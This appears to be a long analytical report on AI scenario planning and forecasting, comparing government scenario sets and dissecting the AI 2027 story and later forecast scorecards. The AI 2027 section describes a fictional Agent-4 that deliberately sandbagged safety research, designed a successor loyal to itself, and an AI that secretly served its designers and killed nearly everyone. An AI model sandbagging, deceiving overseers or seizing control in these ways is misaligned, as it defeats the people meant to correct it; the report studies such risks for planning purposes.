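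The office expects less access at high capability because such systems need enormous amounts of computing power and data, which few companies can afford. But it also notes in its annex that the gap between open and closed models has shrunk even during rapid progress. The missing combination of high capability and wide access is therefore plausible enough to test.

A planner can fill these gaps by adapting an existing scenario. For example, a planner who wants a world of capable but little-used agents could start with Take-Off, lower adoption and labour displacement to 1, and rewrite whatever no longer fits. AI companies and criminals would still use their agents fully, but most employers would not.

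### How many scenarios to keep

Adding scenarios makes a set more complete but also more work to use. Testing ten policies takes 50 assessments with five scenarios and 100 with ten. GO-Science kept five scenarios, and Policy Horizons Canada kept four. CFG wanted no more than about ten, to avoid overwhelming its readers.

In close cases, CFG kept a variation only if it changed what the scenario would mean for decisions. CFG first expected an arms race between the United States and China to end in open conflict, but its experts pointed out that the two countries might instead settle into a long standoff. CFG wrote both endings because they call for different policies. This rule is a better guide to how many scenarios to write than any fixed number. If two scenarios would lead a department to do the same thing, it can drop one of them.

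Scenario writers risk choosing combinations for their relevance instead of their plausibility without anybody noticing. CFG said it left out powerful open models that cause no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy, not because the combination was unlikely. But a ministry considering a ban on such models also needs to know what it would lose.

### What checking pairs can miss

A scenario can be impossible even when every pair of its assumptions is possible. Suppose a company has only the chips that trained its model. Steinhardt estimates that in 2030 it could run either 300,000 copies at a modest speed or 2,400 copies at 125 times human speed. It could run 300,000 copies at the higher speed only with 125 times as many chips. So a scenario can combine any two of "no extra chips", "300,000 copies" and "125 times human speed", but not all three.

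CFG therefore checked some groups of three as well. Checking all of them would have been impractical, because nine yes-or-no factors produce 672 groups of three values, more than the 512 full combinations. A more practical method is to rule out combinations by checking pairs first, then have someone read each remaining combination as a whole.

Rejecting a group of three can also go wrong. CFG ruled out futures with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others and the American lead over China is less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American. But if it is Chinese, the American lead is negative, and therefore less than a year, so the rule also excludes futures in which a Chinese developer is far ahead. GO-Science, by contrast, considers it possible that China will overtake the United States if progress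 slows.

People can also disagree about whether an ordinary pair of outcomes is plausible. CFG called an AI arms race unrealistic unless AI can automate AI research. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, AI only speeds up that research, but state cyberwarfare and conflict in East Asia have already pushed cooperation down to 2. The definitions differ somewhat, but a planner who used only CFG's scenarios would get a different idea of what can go wrong in a decade of slow AI progress than one who used only GO-Science's.

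### Votes and the loss of extremes

A vote picks the scenarios that most people find interesting, which may leave out one that a minority considers vital. Suppose 70 experts each choose five of 13 scenarios, so that the average scenario gets about 27 votes. If 20 experts, more than a quarter of the group, consider a scenario essential and nobody else chooses it, it falls below the average and will probably be dropped.

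GO-Science does not publish the votes in its account of the method, but the final 2023 set clearly left out high global cooperation. This was one of the two outcomes for its factor, so it appeared in half of the original 32 combinations, yet no final scenario scored above 3 for cooperation. The decision to avoid favourable futures may explain this as well as the vote does. The office partly corrected the gap in 2026 with Augmented Growth, which scores 5.

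Planners could instead choose scenarios so that each extreme of each factor appears in at least one. They could also include the combination that experts disagree about most. Ritchey advises analysts to stay open to combinations that seem "just plain weird", because these are sometimes new ideas rather than mistakes.

### When the range itself is too narrow

If the range set for a factor is wrong, combining the factors differently won't fix it. In 2023, GO-Science set the low end of its AI capability scale for 2030 at systems that only respond to requests, under human oversight. By 2026, people were using agents that worked alone for hours, so that low end was already out of date.

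The 2026 range is also already becoming outdated. On the slowest trajectory for 2030, AI can do tasks that take an expert days but struggles to produce novel insights. By November 2026, the best agents could complete tasks of about a working week, at least in software, and OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The OECD's "Progress Slows" scenario has the same problem, since its projection for software in mid-2030 is about 48 hours of work. Agents still fall short of even the slow scenarios in other ways, especially in messy office work, but a planner who uses these sets in 2027 should raise the lower limit for coding, mathematics and hacking.

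Expert opinion helped to set these limits. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people, eight at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute. The interviewees' expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, though all considered a wide range plausible. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep commercial interests out, but this also excluded the people who know most about unreleased models. GO-Science consulted some people from industry, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

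The sets are also less independent than they look. Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, advised both GO-Science and CFG. CFG took some of its upper limits for computing power from AI 2027, and several people from that project commented on CFG's drafts. When three sets agree on what is plausible, this may partly be because the same people influenced them.

A planner can keep a set of scenarios usable for longer by writing a reason and a date next to each limit and each rejected pair. In the example with eight combinations, the entry might be "December 2026: no agent completes month-long projects without learning on the job". If an agent later does this, the planner can restore the two combinations rejected for that reason, one of which describes an agent that anybody can run privately.

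## Writing one detailed path, as in AI 2027

The five scenarios from the Government Office for Science mostly describe the world in 2030 and can leave open how it got there. A dated story has to explain how each period leads to the next, so its writers describe one period, ask what the people and AI systems in it would do next, and use the answer to write the following period.

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a detailed scenario of this kind in August 2021, in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". More than a year before ChatGPT came out, he predicted that models would reason in writing before answering, that America would restrict chip exports and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* cites these successes but says the post also got many things wrong. Kokotajlo had planned to continue the story past human-level AI but "chickened out"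 and stopped at 2026, according to the announcement of AI 2027 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. OpenAI hired him a year after the post, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

### How the authors wrote it

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. He, Kokotajlo and later Thomas Larsen worked through the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

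AI 2027 mainly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to cover 2025 and 2026. In the story, AI greatly speeds up its own development from 2027, so the scenario has to rely more on models and guesses from then on.

AI 2027 also drew on about 25 war games, or tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as the president or the head of an AI company, hear what has happened and decide what to do. The games help because a writer working alone can easily make everyone react in whatever way suits the plot. Still, 25 games can only show that a reaction is possible, not how often a real president would choose it. More than 100 people also commented on the story, including dozens of experts on AI technology and governance.

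AI 2027 comes with separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, the arrival of superhuman coders and the speed of take-off. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says the story was only partly based on them. The computing forecast came early and went straight into the story. The forecasts of superhuman coders and take-off came later and mainly explained dates already in the story, because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

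The AI 2027 team also had to decide how surprising to make the story. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Over three years, the chance of at least one such event is 67%, but a writer who always picks the most likely next month will include none, and the story will be unrealistically calm. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few surprises, though he notes that each one gives critics something to attack.

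### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. The last column of the table shows how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms compared with people working without AI.

| Date in the story | Agent | Ability | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Quick at well-defined coding, poor at long tasks | 1.5 times |
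| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly as good as the top research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Better than the best human coder | 4 times, rising to 10 by June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better than any person at AI research | 50 times |

Agent-2 never finishes training. Every day OpenBrain updates it on data that the previous day's version generated. The company also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. AI 2027 estimates 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour, or $4 billion a year. The agent's continual learning is centralised, in that the company decides what it practises.

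In the ending where the race continues, AI 2027 dates four milestones. AI surpasses the best human coder in March 2027 and the best human AI researcher in August. It is vastly better than any human researcher at AI research by November, and by December it is much better than the best person at every cognitive task, which AI 2027 calls superintelligence.

### One step, from February to March 2027

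In AI 2027, OpenBrain has thousands of copies of Agent-2 in February 2027, and Chinese spies have just stolen the model. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which can do all the coding in AI research. The table lists what has to be true for the events of March to follow from those of February.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months | Data from METR |
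| By March 2027, agents succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person years | A model that extends METR's data and assumes the doublings keep getting faster |
| An agent with that horizon can do all the coding in AI research | Judgement |
| OpenBrain can run 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed on 6% of its computing power | A model of computing power, and a guess about Agent-3's size |
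| Agents do better when they think in long lists of numbers instead of words | An early experiment at Meta, and judgement that the method will soon pay off |
| Agents can mark open-ended work well enough to train on it | Data for maths and coding, judgement for the rest |
| Automating all coding makes research only four times as fast | Judgement, informed by a model of take-off |

The third claim affects the date most. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each estimated the 80% time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. They started from 15 minutes, the horizon of the best model in March 2025, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The dates below use only these central values and assume 2,000 working hours per year.

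| Horizon needed | Doublings | Date if the doubling time stays the same | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

None of these dates is as early as March 2027. The full model can produce earlier dates because it draws each number from a wide range and includes AI speeding up research well before AI can do all the coding. So the March step depends both on METR's trend and on agents already being a great help with research in 2025 and 2026.

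The number of coders is easier to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume in *Footnotes* that each superhuman coder uses about four copies of Agent-3, so 200,000 copies make 50,000 coders. At 30 times human speed, these coders do as much coding as 1.5 million of the best engineers. Research speeds up only from three times its normal pace to four, because people still have to choose the experiments and the experiments still need chips. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so AI as a whole improves 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 times as fast. *Footnotes* rounds this down to two.

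### What the year 2027 meant

When Kokotajlo and Lifland started writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI. By the time they published, his median was somewhat later, and the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. They kept 2027 because they still considered it the most likely single year.

The most likely year for an event can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that it arrives after 2027.

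Many readers nevertheless took the title as a prediction. AI 2027 first explained the difference in a footnote, and in November 2025 its authors added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". By then the story had reached many people outside AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and describes it as a report "predicting dire outcomes". The authors are partly responsible for this reading, since they wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy and wanted people to judge the scenario partly as a forecast.

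### One vote and two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to the model, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese company DeepCent only two months behind.

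In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's, and Agent-5 gradually wins the trust of officials. In 2028, America and China let AI run new industrial zones full of robots. The next year they agree to replace their rival AIs with a jointly designed one. The new AI secretly serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

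In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the connection between Agent-4's copies and questions them separately, and they give contradictory answers about their research. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model that reasons in readable English. The new model makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. It recovers because the President has its leading rivals sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. People stay in control, but a small group of executives and officials now directs the most powerful AI.

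AI 2027 has two endings. The race ending was written first, as the most plausible continuation. The slowdown ending describes what would most likely keep people in control from the same starting point, so it shows how things could go well but is little guide to how likely that is. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, agrees that humanity gets luckier in this ending than it should. The team tried for some time to write a version with a longer pause, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic.

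### What a detailed story makes visible

Describing events month by month raises questions that a general scenario can skip. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. But the agreement defines deployment as release to outside users, and OpenBrain uses Agent-3 only internally, so the British government is still uninformed in May 2027. The White House doesn't give Britain and other close allies limited access to Agent-3 until August. A British official can check today whether real agreements define deployment the same way.

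Detail also lets readers find mistakes that they couldn't find if AI 2027 said only that China steals the model. In its account of the theft, about 25 servers each leak 4% of a three-terabyte file at up to one gigabyte a second, which takes about two minutes. The low speed is supposed to avoid attention, but if all the servers leak at once, they use about a quarter of the data centre's outgoing capacity, which somebody would probably notice. If they take turns, the theft lasts 50 minutes, which still fits into the two hours allotted in the story.

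AI 2027 included forecasts for test scores, revenue and electricity use. The follow-up *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as the story. The code for the timelines model was also published, and it turned out to contain an error in how it estimated AI's contribution to research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. The halfway figure should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting this moved the model's median by about nine months.

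### Disputes about the timelines model

Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, asked why time horizons should become infinite in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland replied that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks, since an agent that can do 100-year tasks can already plan and correct its mistakes. He wrote down several intuitions like this before seeing what they implied, then fitted the curve to them as well as he could. He now gives a 90% chance that time horizons will keep doubling faster and faster, up from 45% in 2025.

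This is a good reason to expect acceleration, but it does little to narrow the range of likely dates. If each doubling took 3% less time than the last instead of 10%, the April 2028 date in the earlier table would move to early 2030. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting this curve one of the model's biggest limitations.

*Timelines Forecast* contains a second model, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* objects that an agent that passes this test might still be very far from doing all the coding at an AI company. Lifland and Jurkovic had allowed for this by estimating how long AI would take to close each remaining gap. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's median estimates add up to 43 months and Jurkovic's to 33. But they also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whose medians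 add up to 75 months.

The forecasters disagree most about how long it will take agents to work without automatic feedback, such as tests that show whether a program is correct. Lifland allowed six months and Jurkovic three, while the outside forecasters allowed 18. Their caution looks reasonable, because agents in 2026 were still much weaker at work that can't be checked automatically.

In May 2025, after feedback, Lifland moved the medians of both models about two years later, to 2029 and 2030. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point. With these revisions, the forecasters conceded much of the criticism of the old model, but not that a 2027 arrival was implausible.

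### Disputes about take-off and politics

In AI 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything in only about a year. Critics of rapid take-off argue that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow this down, and the story includes such a shortage. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at 50 times human speed, equal to 15 million researchers, but research goes only 50 times as fast. AI 2027 estimates that any speed-up beyond about 25 times requires AI to be better than the best people at choosing experiments. A reader who doubts that AI will soon have such judgement should therefore expect the take-off to stall at a speed-up of around 25 times.

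AI 2027 says its one-year take-off could plausibly be up to five times shorter or longer, or anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Lifland adds that the speed of take-off depends on when it starts. If AI learns to do all the coding soon, that suggests progress takes relatively little computing power and research, so the later steps should be quick too. A planner who moves the story to the 2030s should therefore also slow the take-off.

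Slow adoption, the main theme of "AI as normal technology", hardly affects the story before July 2027, because until then OpenBrain keeps its best agents to itself. It matters much more from 2028, when factories have to produce robots in huge numbers. AI 2027 argues that this could still happen quickly, because superintelligent AI would manage the work and governments would waive the rules. It compares this to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks. In the slowdown ending, it calculates that converting a tenth of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. That figure relies on a guess that a robot is about as hard to build as a car.

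The political assumptions are harder to defend with calculations. If two of the ten committee members changed their votes, the story would switch from one ending to the other, and no model can forecast a vote like that. AI 2027 argues that an unlikely but specific account is still useful because it gives other people something to correct, and the project offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A story about a race with China might also encourage such a race. AI 2027 expresses hope that the events it describes never happen and says that neither ending is a recommendation.

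### AI 2040, a recommended path

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*. It also describes events step by step, but they show what the group thinks governments *should* do. In this story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but America and China agree to delay it until 2040. Their plan, Plan A, lets AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then pauses development. It relies on inspections, which the group considers feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres.

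*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The low odds of Plan A happening would be a serious problem for a forecast, but they matter less for a recommendation, which only has to be achievable and better than the alternatives.

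A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might discover how to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centres much less useful. The reader wanted governments to restrict the publication of new methods as well. Another commenter replied that Plan A is already meant to slow research on algorithms. Kokotajlo worried that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter limits if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

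## Assigning probabilities and checking scenarios against events

A minister who receives five scenarios will probably ask which is most likely. The Government Office for Science and the OECD decline to say, while other groups publish probabilities and dates. Enough time has passed to compare some of these forecasts and scenarios with what happened.

### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

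Hobbs and colleagues give the OECD's four scenarios no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress, and the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four. The Government Office for Science objects more strongly to assigning probabilities, holding that calculated probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty.

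Numbers can also mislead people. Officials who hear that one scenario has a 45% chance may prepare only for that one. Journalists misread dates too. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a correction from January 2026, in which the AI Futures Project told the press that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

Forecasters reply that planners who refuse to state probabilities still use them. Suppose a retraining programme costs £100 million and would save £1 billion if agents take over most office work by 2030, but nothing otherwise. The programme is worth the money if the chance of that happening is above 10%. A department that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 10%, but nobody can challenge that estimate because the department has not written it down.

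Even the number of scenarios implies a weighting. In the British set, progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. A department that gives all five equal attention treats take-off as having a one-in-five chance. If the office had written a second take-off scenario, that chance would have risen to one in three without any new evidence.

The OECD paper also uses some probabilities. Saying that the evidence cannot rule out a scenario implies that its chance is more than negligible, and the interviewed experts mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios. So the forecasters are right that planners cannot avoid probabilities, but whether anyone can estimate them well has to be judged from the forecasters' record.

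### A more detailed story is less likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, because the longer version is true only if the shorter one is true and the new detail is too. People often judge the longer version more likely anyway, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The second estimate was higher, probably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

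Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 80% per step, it is 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily believe the whole scenario will probably happen.

In AI 2027, the step from February to March 2027, only one month of the story, depends on seven claims, several of which rest mainly on judgement. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were true, there would be about a 48% chance that all seven were true.

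Most policies do not depend on the whole story coming true, though. If spies steal a model in June instead of February, or from a different company, the lesson for security is much the same. Several routes can also lead to the same outcome, and people tend to underestimate how much this raises its probability. Five independent routes with a 15% chance each give a 56% chance that at least one happens. It therefore makes more sense to assign a probability to a broad outcome, such as "criminals can run a private copy of a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by the end of 2027", and use the detailed story to understand how it might happen.

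### What the current forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slows AI down. They also forecast an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

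The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) a different question. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and the institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The table also includes Daniel Kokotajlo's and Ege Erdil's forecasts from their November debate.

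| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | When would a company rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI? | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Will AI that can automate all white-collar work arrive before 2028? | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | Will an intelligence explosion produce AI better than any human expert before 2029? | Above 50% |
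| Erdil | The same question | About 20% |
| Erdil | When will full automation arrive? | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | When will AI beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century? | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same question | Median 2050 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree much less on the question they both answered than the dates of 2027 and 2040 suggest. The 2040 date is for full automation, which presumably includes physical work and so requires robots and the factories to build them. A good part of the gap between the dates therefore comes from the difference in milestones.

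The gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel is harder to explain this way. Automating all white-collar work and beating strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation are very similar achievements, yet the forecast dates are about 20 years apart. The panel's question is stricter because one occupation where AI lags can delay the date by years, but more lenient because AI only has to beat the 90th percentile, not the top experts. The panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra and METR's study, and some members may have changed their minds since. Still, most of the 20-year gap looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

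The importance of the choice of milestone also depends on how fast a forecaster expects take-off to be. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected about one year between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland about two, so swapping one milestone for the other would shift their dates by only about one or two years. Someone who expects a slow take-off might put decades between the two.

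The panel's dates are conditional on the milestone arriving this century. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that it won't, a conditional median of 2050 means a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 assumes no large deliberate slowdown, so a government considering one cannot read it as a forecast of what will happen.

### Milestones that are easy to misread

A company could pass the AI Futures Project's research milestone without laying anyone off. The milestone compares AI researchers working alone with people working alone, and a company that has both would probably keep both for a while.

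OpenAI's own target has a similar problem. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer figures from OpenAI. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

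These reports are consistent, because an intern is allowed to ask for help. But someone who heard only that OpenAI had built its research intern would probably expect it to succeed more than 46% of the time on an afternoon's work. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anyone using that date in a scenario should decide now what would count as meeting it.

### A forecast that moved twice in a year

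Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change in his median partly to METR's new task suite and partly to newly tested models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

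Kokotajlo shifted his forecast partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new pace. So a large part of the shift could come from a change of opinion about what the job requires, rather than from a measurement.

The group recognises this weakness in its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The update adds a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It estimates how quickly the gain in speed doubles (the gain is 0.5 if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast) and extends the trend until it reaches the level that an Automated Coder would provide.

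In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November, he and his co-authors all expected one in 2027, mainly because of METR's study. They calculate from the study that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it used to be because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive in the group.

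Lifland and colleagues then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. That result is somewhat suspect because it relies on the model's most unusual runs, which may match METR's number for the wrong reasons. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later.

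METR's study is also a weak basis for such a large revision. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. At the low end of METR's range, total progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24 times. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the topic is urgent and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

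The figure of less than 4% is good evidence for planners who distrust probabilities, since a careful group with an elaborate model was very surprised within three months. But outsiders know about the surprise only because the group had published its numbers, which also meant that it had to look for an explanation. When a scenario without probabilities turns out to be too slow, the people who wrote it can say they never called it likely.

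### Scoring the OECD's curves

The OECD's projections start from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 and a doubling time of seven months. The table shows the time horizon the best agents would have under each rule 15 months later, in November 2026. The last column starts instead from 214 minutes, the figure METR gave GPT-5 after enlarging its task suite in January 2026.

| Projection | From 137 minutes | From 214 minutes |
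|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Progress slows | 8.5 hours | 13.2 hours |
| Progress continues | 10.1 hours | 15.8 hours |
| Progress accelerates | 11.2 hours | 17.4 hours |

Faisal reports that METR's November update found the best models could finish tasks about a working week long, or roughly 40 hours. That is four times the steady projection and more than three times the accelerating one. The steady projection reaches 40 hours only in January 2028, and the accelerating one in about September 2027.

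The change of task suite explains some of this gap. The steady curve was too low by 2.0 doublings, and starting it from 214 minutes removes 0.6 of them, or about a third. The rest comes mainly from a shorter doubling time. However, METR changed its suite again in November, so a clean comparison would need GPT-5's result on the newest tasks.

Errors in the human times explain little of the gap, because most of them would move GPT-5's horizon too. The exception is the bias METR suspects in its longest tasks. Reducing the new result by 60%, the largest correction METR considered possible, would bring it from 40 hours to 16, which is what the steady curve gives from 214 minutes. So the OECD's steady projection could still be right, but only if several uncertain corrections are all in its favor.

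This shows that the range of projections was too narrow, though it is not a failed forecast, because Hobbs and colleagues call the projections illustrative. The three curves that keep rising all start with the same seven-month doubling time, so after 15 months they differ by a factor of only 1.3. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's time horizon on the original suite ran from 68 to 281 minutes, a factor of four. The scenarios for late 2026 therefore differed less from each other than the plausible values for their shared starting point did. A better set would also have varied the starting horizon and the first doubling time.

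*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also expected a slowdown, which it guessed would come in 2026 or 2027. It reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and, like the OECD, expected the supply of computing power to limit trial-and-error training. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but it could still slow in 2027.

### Cotra's January forecast and March revision

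Ajeya Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best measured agent had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40.

In March, Cotra wrote that these numbers already looked much too low. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. She raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

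The November figure of about 40 hours lies at the 80th percentile of the January forecast. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 50 hours at the end of December, slightly above that percentile. So the January forecast was too low, but outcomes should exceed the 80th percentile one time in five. The March guess now looks too high by a factor of about two. Cotra seems to have overcorrected, though the new suite contains more open-ended tasks, and the same agents might have a longer horizon on the old kind of task.

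Forecasts like this may soon become impossible to score. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time, so it may not be much harder than several shorter tasks. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large human team would need. Under that definition, a forecast of "100 hours" would mean something different.

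### The grades for AI 2027

The most thorough published grading of AI 2027 is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's co-authors. It compares how long each development took in reality with how long it took in the story. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The increase took six months instead of two, so on this measure the world moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

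Across all the quantitative predictions for 2025, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%. The first estimate depended on the method of averaging. It was between 58% and 66% when the authors averaged over categories of prediction, but 75% or 84% when they averaged over individual predictions. They prefer the lower figures. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that agents would impress people in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice.

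The individual results vary a good deal:

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the timelines model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same, against the curve on the published graph | A steeper path, drawn in error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
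| AI's speed-up of software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Behind schedule |

The two rows for the time horizon show that a grade can depend heavily on which prediction is checked. The same measurements were slightly ahead of the model's central path but far behind the line shown to readers.

At 65% of the story's pace, the take-off that AI 2027 sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February they also considered AI's contribution to research behind schedule. By November, the group thought that AI was speeding up overall progress by an amount the story doesn't reach until five months later. The two measures differ slightly, but a planner who had postponed the fast scenario by two years because of the February grade would have had to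 reverse that decision within nine months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, which is a reason for caution. They published every prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, so others can average the results differently.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of AI have also been wrong in the other direction. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by about August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls that progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate but included no very large jump. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes. The best agents had passed eight hours by February 2026, about half a year after the August date. Greenblatt then underestimated AI's effect on research in 2026.

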